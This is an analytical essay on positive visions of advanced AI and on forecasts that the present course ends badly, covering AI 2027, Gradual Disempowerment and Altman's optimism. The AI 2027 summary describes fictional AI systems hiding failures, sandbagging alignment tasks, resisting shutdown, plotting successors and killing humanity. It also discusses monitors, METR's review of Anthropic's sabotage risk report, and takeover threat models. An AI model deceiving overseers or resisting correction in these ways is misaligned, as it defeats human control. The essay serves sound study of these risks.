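# Positive visions of a good outcome from advanced AI, and why catastrophe is often judged more likely

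## What counts as a positive vision and as a default

A positive vision of advanced AI is a description of a future with very capable AI that its author would want. Philosophers, company executives, programmers and forecasters have written them, and they range from lists of cured diseases to schemes for dividing up the galaxies. There is also a larger literature of warnings, in which AI kills everyone, escapes human control or puts a few people permanently in charge. Some authors contribute to both. A person can consistently believe that a wonderful future is within reach and that the world is currently heading somewhere else. Whether both beliefs are true depends heavily on what "good" and "default" mean, and writers on the subject tend to leave these words vague.

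### The basic terms

In December 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month.

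Most visions assume much more than this, namely transformative AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined this as AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns only effects, so it covers systems that look nothing like a human mind, while software that speeds up office work falls far short of it. Because readers kept underestimating the size of change this implies, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. These measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or either world war.

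Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Those goals may be good or bad, so a perfectly aligned system would faithfully serve a dictator who used it.

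Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that becomes practically impossible to change. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives the example of space settlement. If AI drives an industrial explosion, settlement beyond the solar system could begin within years or decades. The first round of claims would cover essentially all the resources that anyone will ever reach, so the rules set for that round would be permanent.

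### Destinations and processes

Some visions describe a place to end up. Others describe a way of going on, and leave the place open. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these "destination" and "generator" visions; "process" is a plainer word for a generator. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, and the survey uses "post-AGI" for a world that transformative AI has already reshaped.)

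One destination in the survey is a "cosmic bargain", in which humanity makes a deal with AI systems that could take everything, accepting a limited share of the universe in return for survival and a good life within it. The deal fixes the structure of the future once, whereas liberal pluralism is a process in which many communities pursue their own ideas of the good life, nobody may impose a utopia on anyone else, and people can always leave their community. The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a framework in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, decades before anyone applied it to AI.

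A positive vision can specify a process rather than an end state and still concentrate power. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a single powerful system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, act only where those wishes agree strongly, and halt visibly where they don't. That system, and whoever sets its starting conditions, would have extraordinary power.

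A destination vision fails if the world ends up anywhere else, while a process vision can succeed even in a world its author would find bizarre, as long as people there can still notice their mistakes and correct them. A cosmic bargain therefore aims for lock-in, which would ruin a pluralist order. But a pluralist order also needs some permanence, because a rule against permanent rules has to be more or less permanent itself, and some authority that no one can exit has to enforce the right of exit. The survey's partial answer is to copy constitutions, which are hard but not impossible to amend, though it concedes that rules become effectively locked in if the bar for changing them is high enough.

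### The default as a conditional forecast

The default trajectory is what one expects to happen if present incentives continue without major new policy. To make an all-things-considered forecast, one can't assume these conditions and must also guess whether such policy will come.

Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance if governments do nothing new and a 10% chance if they act. She gives governments a 40% chance of acting. Her default forecast is 50%, and her all-things-considered forecast is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Both forecasts reflect the same beliefs, so comparing her default forecast with a colleague's all-things-considered forecast of 34% may suggest that they disagree when they don't.

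Authors also differ over what "nothing new" excludes. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how good the future would be, given that humanity survives, "assuming no serious, coordinated efforts to promote the overall best outcomes". A strict safety treaty could be consistent with that assumption, because it would aim to prevent disaster rather than to promote the best outcome. A forecaster of AI takeover would count the same treaty as a departure from the default. The default also changes over time as new laws become part of the present course, so a forecast made in 2024 has a different baseline from one made in late 2026.

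A positive vision is not a forecast, so people can recommend one even if they think it improbable. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, a forum post announcing the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, described the scenario as a "best guess positive vision" rather than a straightforward prediction. Showing that a vision is impossible or undesirable weakens it much more than showing that it is unlikely.

### Why warnings outnumber visions

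In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill complains that almost no one has set out a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* says the best plan on offer still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Both complaints are somewhat overstated, since *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* found enough material for five families of vision and several visions that fit none of them. But few visions describe their political arrangements. The heads of AI companies usually point to cured diseases, cheap energy and better schooling, and as MacAskill says, AI on this scale would not simply produce today's world with more money and better health.

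Hopes for AI also became less ambitious as the technology came closer. Laine and Hinder (2024), in *Positive visions for AI*, recall that the AI safety movement grew out of a mailing list whose members discussed, and aimed for, colonising the universe. They attribute the change partly to safety researchers who came to think disaster likely.

People agree more readily about disaster than about flourishing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher held that governments should aim to reduce misery rather than try to increase happiness, partly because everyone knows misery from experience, while new forms of happiness are "theoretical, unreal things". Laukkonen and colleagues write that AI research concentrates on preventing harm because harm is easier to measure and researchers can justify avoiding it whatever values are at stake. For example, a developer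 can count how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but would have to define living well before counting how often the model helped someone do it.

However, people only partly agree on what counts as a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse list moral outlooks on which the present world is already a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion would point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable disease, and many religious believers to the fact that most people follow the wrong faith. These groups would all recognise a plague that killed everyone as a disaster, but they would agree on little else. Some people even defend human extinction. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, hoped that humanity would hand the future to its machines as parents do to their children.

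Plato's *Republic* was meant as a picture of justice, but Popper saw in it a rigid class order, censorship and official lies. He thought any attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint would lead to similar results. The plan would have consequences nobody foresaw, the planners would need more power to cope with them, and they would end up reshaping people to fit the plan and excusing the suffering as necessary. He preferred "piecemeal" reform, which changes one institution at a time and watches what happens. People carrying out a reform can find it hard to tell which kind it is, and even Popper, in the early 1940s, counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

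In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky argues that describing a utopia in detail makes it unappealing. It sounds dull because it has no conflict, homogeneous because a writer can only show a few ways of living, and alien because readers miss things about their own lives that they could not have named. He tested a range of utopias, some from the literature and some his own, on several hundred people, and none reached an average of 4 out of 5. The highest-rated was a world in which everyone is rich and may do as they like, which is closer to a process than an outcome and gives readers almost nothing to picture. The survey is small and Karnofsky wrote some of the entries himself, so it is better evidence about how utopias are described than about which futures would be good. Karnofsky similarly concludes that today's world would probably have sounded like a nightmare, too, if described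 to someone living a thousand years ago.

### The case for writing them anyway

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives three reasons to keep developing positive visions. First, a stated goal lets people reason backwards to the institutions and decisions that might lead there, whereas "not a catastrophe" covers too many different worlds to give them a direction. Most visions are weak on how to get there, however, which limits their use for this purpose. Second, humanity may avoid failure and still fall far short of what it could have had. Third, some people find a constant focus on catastrophe paralysing and work better with something to aim at, though the survey offers no data for this psychological claim.

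Popper would object that planning backwards is unnecessary, since people can fix visible problems one by one without a grand goal. MacAskill's reply, published by Forethought, is that the problems will arrive all at once and some of the remedies conflict. For example, speeding AI up could bring cures for diseases sooner, while slowing it down could allow more time for security and wiser decisions. Someone who refuses to say where society should be going has no way to rank the two. The reply is persuasive where the trade-offs are real, but it doesn't require a full utopia. MacAskill himself wants only "viatopia", a halfway state from which society could steer towards a very good future.

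### Four outcomes

Arguments about whether AI will "go well" regularly run together four different outcomes.

Extinction is the simplest form of catastrophe. Lasting loss of human control is a separate outcome, which people can survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* follows the International AI Safety Report in defining loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, humans might live on in a dystopia or at the margins of a world that others run. Writers often group this outcome with extinction. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, "not surviving" covers both a pandemic that kills everyone and a takeover by AI systems that leave humans alive but create nothing of value.

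The next outcome is survival in a future that is mediocre compared with what was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at a time, all free and wonderfully happy, with war gone and nature restored. They argue that even this could miss most of the available value, for example by mistreating vast numbers of digital minds or by staying small when it could have filled a galaxy. The last outcome is a near-best future, which achieves at least 90% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They set that best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

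These four categories do not cover every outcome. A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, and if a human dictator had obedient AI, a human would be in control but most people would not. The categories can also overlap. A society run by AI systems with excellent values might count as a lasting loss of control on any view, and also as near-best on some moral views.

The same forecast can make a good outcome likely or unlikely, depending on what "good" means. Suppose an imaginary forecaster gives extinction a 5% chance, lasting loss of control 10%, a mediocre but pleasant future 80% and a near-best future 5%. A good outcome then has an 85% chance if "good" means that people survive and stay in charge, but only a 5% chance if it means near-best.

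People disagree about how low the mediocre future should rank. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by gambles, so that one future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is worth as much as a guarantee of the second. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* applies this scale to a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of the very best future, with extinction within a few hundred years otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that their own intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, but they argue that this intuition is wrong. A reader who trusts it will count the common-sense utopia as a good outcome and, given the imaginary forecaster's numbers, be fairly optimistic about the future.

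## Two accounts of where the present course leads

Two works from 2025 describe in detail how the present course could end badly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In it, AI systems take over AI research, outgrow human supervision within about a year and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever turns on them.

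### From automated coding to a vote

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, by asking at each step what would happen next. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its stated goal was predictive accuracy. A story with this much detail is bound to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted that a vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when each one is unlikely.

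OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to stay ahead of its American rivals and of DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. AI 2027 measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 3, the company makes three weeks' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By March 2027 the model Agent-3 can do any coding task that the best engineers can, faster and more cheaply, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier reaches only 4, because experiments still need computing power and someone still has to choose the right ones.

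Then AI gets good at choosing them. OpenBrain uses its automated coders to build exercises in research judgement, and by September 2027 Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies running, the multiplier is about 50, so the company makes roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. (Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace.)

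Meanwhile, the Chinese government has pooled the country's AI research and stolen the weights of Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the model. DeepCent is about two months behind, which limits how careful OpenBrain can be. OpenBrain could stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but a three-month stop would put DeepCent in front, and American officials believe that whoever leads will control the future. DeepCent can't stop either, since it is already losing. Both sides might prefer everyone to slow down, but each loses by slowing down alone. A company also gives up more by pausing when research is faster. If AI makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, a two-month pause means forgoing 100 months of progress at the ordinary pace, or more than eight years, as long as that many improvements remain to be found.

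The models also become misaligned because of how they are trained. Most of their training rewards success at hard tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. But where researchers can't check the answers, training can't distinguish an honest claim from one that only looks honest. Agent-3 ends up flattering people and hiding its failures, though it doesn't plot against anyone. Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plots to build a successor that shares these aims.

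AI 2027 depends heavily on a guess that by spring 2027 the best models will reason in long lists of numbers instead of English text, so people can't simply read their reasoning. It acknowledges that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the scenario becomes considerably more hopeful.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's monitors notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes the copies better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. But probes give false alarms, and all the evidence is circumstantial. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government creates a joint Oversight Committee with the company. In October 2027, the committee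 has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### Two endings and one the authors left out

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and quick fixes remove the warning signs. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust mostly by giving them excellent advice. China, now frightened of its own models as well, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President sees no reason to stop while America is winning. Both countries hand their weapons and factories over to AI. In 2029 they sign a peace treaty and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, which in fact carries out a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. People enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income until mid-2030, when the new system kills them with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.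 The authors think December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, so AI systems hold power for more than two years before most people see any harm from it.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the vote is 6–4 the other way. Engineers cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. They then question the copies separately, catch them contradicting one another and shut the model down. They replace it with a model that reasons in English and speeds research up about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President takes most of the computing power of five rival American companies, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only about four months later than in the race ending.

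This time the American AI is aligned and obeys the Oversight Committee, which consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. China's AI is still misaligned and secretly betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese Communist Party, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but controlled by the United States. The scenario leaves open whether the committee then gives up its power to Congress and eventually the public, or keeps it for good. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, which is a little harsher than the text, though democracy survives in the better ending only if enough of the committee's ten to twenty members want it to.

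The authors prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they don't recommend the events that follow it. They consider the technical part optimistic. AI systems write most of the tests that declare the superintelligence safe, and the human researchers know they would discover a mistake too late. The political part relies on luck and decent people winning power struggles. The authors call the scenario their best guess at how the world could "successfully muddle through", and add that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it.

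They also tried to write a third ending, closer to what they would endorse. Both leading projects stop after finding egregious misalignment. In negotiations led by people rather than AI systems, the United States and China agree to a treaty that pauses work on AI smarter than humans and is enforced by controlling compute. The best researchers then spend one to twenty years, or longer, on alignment. Many parties share control of the project, and no single party gets unrestricted access to the AI. At the end, a large fraction of humanity has a vote on what the AI should pursue. This might mean giving each person a share of the resources in space and letting people trade, with rules against blackmail.

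The authors dropped this ending because they couldn't make it feel realistic. Their difficulty is weak evidence against it, since large political changes often sound absurd beforehand. Few people in 1980 would have believed a story about a Soviet leader letting the republics go. The team returned to the idea of a negotiated slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. When that came out in July 2026, Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was still on track for a "really scary status quo".

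### How the forecast has fared

When they published the scenario, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach this level, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software.

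In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The early-2026 chapter on automated coding held up well, as did the guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind; the actual gap was nearer seven. China's leaders had not pooled the country's AI companies into one project, as they do in the next chapter. The scenario also depicted more public concern about AI than one survey found, and better security at the leading companies than they had.

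In a simplified version of the group's current model, the dates depend heavily on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, from summer 2026 to spring 2028. However, a study by METR, a group that tests the capabilities of AI systems, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the other estimates unchanged, starting from 1.2 delays the automated coder by about a year, while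 starting from 4 brings it forward by eight months.

These forecasts all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they describe the default course, without any government slowdown. The group has also become less confident of an extremely fast takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, since companies need time to train new models before they benefit from better algorithms. But competition looks tighter than in the scenario. Several American companies are close to the lead, so AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind. A company with a one-month lead has half as much time for caution as OpenBrain had against DeepCent.

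Events have roughly kept to the schedule so far, but this is little evidence for the later steps, in which AIs that do research conceal hostile aims. The forecasters consider everything after 2026 much less grounded. But outsiders have begun to examine whether companies could detect such aims. In March, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the report unredacted. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

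In its October review, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. None of this shows that the models have hidden aims. But if METR is right about why the claim holds, the reassurance will weaken as companies build more capable models. A committee like OpenBrain's would have to decide based on similarly inconclusive evidence.

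### Why institutions serve people

In the slowdown ending, the government eventually gets almost all its revenue from AI companies, "like an impoverished country sitting atop giant oil fields". The scenario mentions this in passing. Kulveit and colleagues consider it close to the central problem, and it would arise even if every AI system did exactly as its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. One answer is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Another is that these institutions can't function without people. The researchers think this dependence may matter more, though we hardly notice it because it has always existed.

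Labour is the clearest case. Companies need workers and so pay them wages, which workers spend on what companies make. Companies therefore have a reason to make what workers want, such as coffee, even if nobody cares about the people who drink it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century.

Governments depend on people for taxes, which gives them a reason to educate the population and keep it productive. They also need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and even a dictator has to keep the security forces reasonably content. This dependence also helps make elections effective, because a result has little effect unless officials, soldiers and taxpayers act on it.

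A cultural idea survives only if people notice it and pass it on, so it usually has to offer them something. Harmful ideas do spread, but those that ruin the communities that adopt them tend to disappear with those communities.

AI could supply all of this. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. If AI can do the complicated work too, people may have no other work to move to. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. AI experts can be copied almost instantly, while human experts take years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people that don't apply to software. Young people and companies may stop investing in human skills before the machines are ready to replace them, which would make the machines more necessary.

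Early prosperity could hide the change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. So rising wages wouldn't show that the theory is wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say over what the economy produces or the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get food, energy or land, because AI-run businesses outbid them and markets stop supplying what people need. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

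This account requires only competition and AIs that are good at their jobs, not a rebellious AI with hidden goals like the one in *AI 2027*. A company's AI may raise profits and a ministry's AI may cut costs, each exactly as instructed, while the people who used to do this work lose the influence that came with it. Aligning each AI with its owner therefore wouldn't prevent this loss.

### A state that lives on AI companies

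A hypothetical country has ten million people, all of whom work, and a flat tax of 30% on wages and on the profits of AI companies. At first, wages total 500 billion a year and AI profits total 100 billion. Decades later, the economy is more than three times as large, but wages have fallen to 50 billion.

| Billions a year | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wages | 500 | 50 |
| AI company profits | 100 | 1,950 |
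| Tax revenue | 180 | 600 |
| Wage tax lost if a strike stops a tenth of all paid work | 15 (8.3% of revenue) | 1.5 (0.25%) |
| Revenue lost if AI companies move a tenth of their profits abroad | 3 (1.7%) | 58.5 (9.75%) |

Before the change, workers could hurt the government much more than AI companies could. Afterwards a strike does it little harm, but it has to avoid antagonising the companies. Schooling also no longer pays for itself. A programme that costs 10 billion a year and raises wages by a tenth used to bring in 15 billion in tax, and now brings in 1.5 billion.

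The citizens may still be better off. The government could pay each of them 40,000 a year and have 200 billion left, more than its former budget. Including what remains of their wages, each would have 43,500 after tax, up from 35,000. But money would now flow mainly from the state to the people, so a government that wanted to silence critics could threaten to stop their payments, and it would lose little revenue if they withheld their taxes in protest.

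The nearest real cases are "rentier states", whose governments are funded by oil or similar income. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so this kind of revenue doesn't have to end democracy in a country with strong institutions. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, while the country in the example may eventually not.

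### How the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

The state can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can just as easily work against people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. AI companies have a similar reason to resist regulation, and replacing workers gives them more money to do so. Friendlier laws then let them replace more workers, and the cycle repeats.

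Cultural change can contribute too. People who love an AI companion have reason to oppose the stigma against such relationships. If AI systems produce most news and entertainment, voters will understand their situation largely through products of the industry they might want to restrain. And once AI systems make and pass on ideas among themselves, ideas that harm people can survive without healthy human communities.

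Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. The payments in the example repair the economic damage but make everyone dependent on the state. If citizens then ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to whatever has already distorted public opinion.

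*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many actors and no single defining event. This makes it hard to guard against, because there may be no single system like Agent-4 to switch off.

### Objections and replies

Critics of *AI 2027* often start with its speed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%. A slower takeoff would help a good deal, because monitors could keep up and governments would see smaller failures before larger ones. But the same chain of events could happen later or more slowly. *AI 2027* describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything within a year, and says this could plausibly take five times as long. Five years is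 enough time to negotiate a treaty, but governments could also spend it racing and not want one. A slow takeoff would also leave more time for gradual disempowerment, so evidence against the first account can strengthen the second.

Both accounts would fail if AI stopped improving. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* shows how widely ideas of the default course differ. Its five scenarios vary by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the technology, and each has two endings. In "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026, and AI becomes either a set of cheap, widely shared tools or a source of constant cybercrime. In "Big AI", a few companies come to dominate the economy. Progress did not actually level off in 2026, which counts against the dates in "Plateau". Steady progress could still lead to a good or bad outcome, and some people who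 expect superintelligence soon also expect the present course to end well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people slowly lose power. Mass unemployment could instead bring strikes, bankruptcies or new governments, any of which might cut off the investment that AI depends on. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that rising wages and growth may prevent a crisis until people have lost most of their leverage. That answer is weaker if jobs disappear quickly or in one profession at a time, because the workers who lost them would protest while the state still needed everyone else.

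Another objection is that people would keep their legal power. Shareholders can collect dividends, and pensioners can vote, without doing paid work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well for a long time on capital or public payments, but cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership gives poor protection during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the important assets before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Legal rights also need someone to enforce them, and if AI systems draft the laws and staff the police, voters will depend on institutions they can't understand or resist.

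The aristocrats, though, are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. They lost their dominance, but many of their families stayed rich for generations. The argument reaches starvation or extinction only by assuming that governments would let AI businesses outbid people for land and energy. A government even slightly accountable to voters could reserve enough of both for people, at little cost to a vastly larger economy. This assumption is the weakest step in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The loss of influence is much more plausible, and whether it counts as a catastrophe depends partly on how much one values self-government when life is comfortable.

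Aligned AI advisers might help people resist. Today a worker or small shareholder has no time to read a thousand-page bill or negotiate with ten thousand others in the same position, and a personal AI could do both. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their proposals. But a company's adviser would be aligned with the company, and might correctly tell its managers to automate before their competitors do. Advice changes the outcome only if it helps people make agreements they can enforce. The outcome also depends on who controls the advisers. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone, and it answers honestly "except on certain topics".

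Coordination may be easier than either account suggests. In *AI 2027*, the technical obstacles to a treaty look manageable. Large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can check that chips are switched off, and tamper-resistant devices could report what the chips are doing. Some cheating would be tolerable, because a hidden data centre with 5% of a country's former compute could do research at only about 5% of the former speed. The characters fail to agree because neither side wants to look weak and neither trusts the engineers' assurances. The Chinese mobilisation that drives the race in the scenario also had not begun by summer 2026. So the race is less inevitable than it appears to OpenBrain's committee, although an agreement would now have to restrain several American companies as well as China.

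Gradual disempowerment is harder to prevent by agreement, because holding back means giving up useful things every year. If some countries preserve human influence at the expense of growth, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems can own, but they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Inspectors could at least count chips under a treaty on compute, but a treaty to preserve human influence would require a way to measure that influence, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

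## The Gentle Singularity and the view that the present course ends well

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor all think AI development can go ahead without a sharp change of course, but their reasons conflict. Altman expects superintelligence soon and thinks people will get used to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and reject the picture of AI as a superintelligent being. If Altman is right about the speed, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for staying calm is much weaker.

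### Altman's essay

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Altman writes that the takeoff has already begun and is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". (The singularity is an old name for the point at which machine intelligence makes the future impossible to predict.) People are amazed that a model can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon wonder when it will write a novel. He expects this pattern to continue because exponential growth looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, so living through it should feel impressive but manageable.

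Several feedback loops drive the growth. AI helps researchers build better AI, revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and eventually robots could mine the ore and run the factories that make more robots. Once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. Altman thinks ideas and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and writes that with plenty of both, "we can theoretically have anything else".

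Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, even though we find our work important. He hopes future jobs will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. He also thinks people will keep one advantage over AI, because we care what other people think and do and don't care much about machines. Because the world would be getting richer so quickly, he argues, it could afford policies that nobody would consider today.

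Some of the essay has proved correct. Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out novel insights, and AI's results in mathematics have borne this out.

The argument from the smooth curve is weaker. Altman imagines AI doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month, which is 10 or 120 times the ordinary pace. In *AI 2027*, AI systems are plotting against their developer when research is moving at 50 times the ordinary pace. The two scenarios therefore allow for similar speeds. Smooth progress can still be too fast for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. Altman's version is gentle because he assumes that people can adapt to almost anything, but he offers little evidence that they can do so at this pace.

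Altman also makes his promise of abundance conditional on "good governance", which he mentions in parentheses and doesn't describe. He comes closest to describing it when he suggests first solving alignment, so that developers can robustly guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds set by society, but Altman doesn't explain how society would set those bounds or who would stop a company that ignored them.

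Between these two steps, only one party would have an obedient superintelligence. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* takes place largely in this interval. Altman gives that party no particular reason to move on to the second step. He also doesn't say what a company should do if it can build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment.

Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long run. The example is good but awkward for his optimistic view, because feeds are far simpler than superintelligence, and companies still run them after more than a decade of complaints.

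### OpenAI's plan for sharing the wealth

In April 2026 OpenAI supplied some of the missing detail in a 13-page policy paper. The company wrote in its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". So OpenAI doesn't expect the present course to end well. It wants large changes to taxes, welfare and ownership while AI development continues. It called its ideas "early and exploratory" and invited others to improve on them.

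Many of the proposals in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* concern work and income. One, according to NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*, is for employers and unions to run trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or output. Each hour would have to produce 25% more than in a 40-hour week. If a trial worked, the employer would make the shorter week permanent or turn the saved hours into paid leave. Another proposal would automatically raise unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash payments when job losses from AI passed a set threshold, and lower them again as conditions improved.

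OpenAI also suggests moving taxation away from wages, with higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and perhaps on automated labour (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These taxes would keep the government solvent in the previous section's hypothetical country, but they wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power.

The most ambitious proposal, which Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, is a Public Wealth Fund. Policymakers and AI companies would agree on how to provide the first assets. The fund could then invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. That way, everyone would own something if income shifted from workers to owners. Gardels notes that the richest 10% of Americans now own 93% of all shares.

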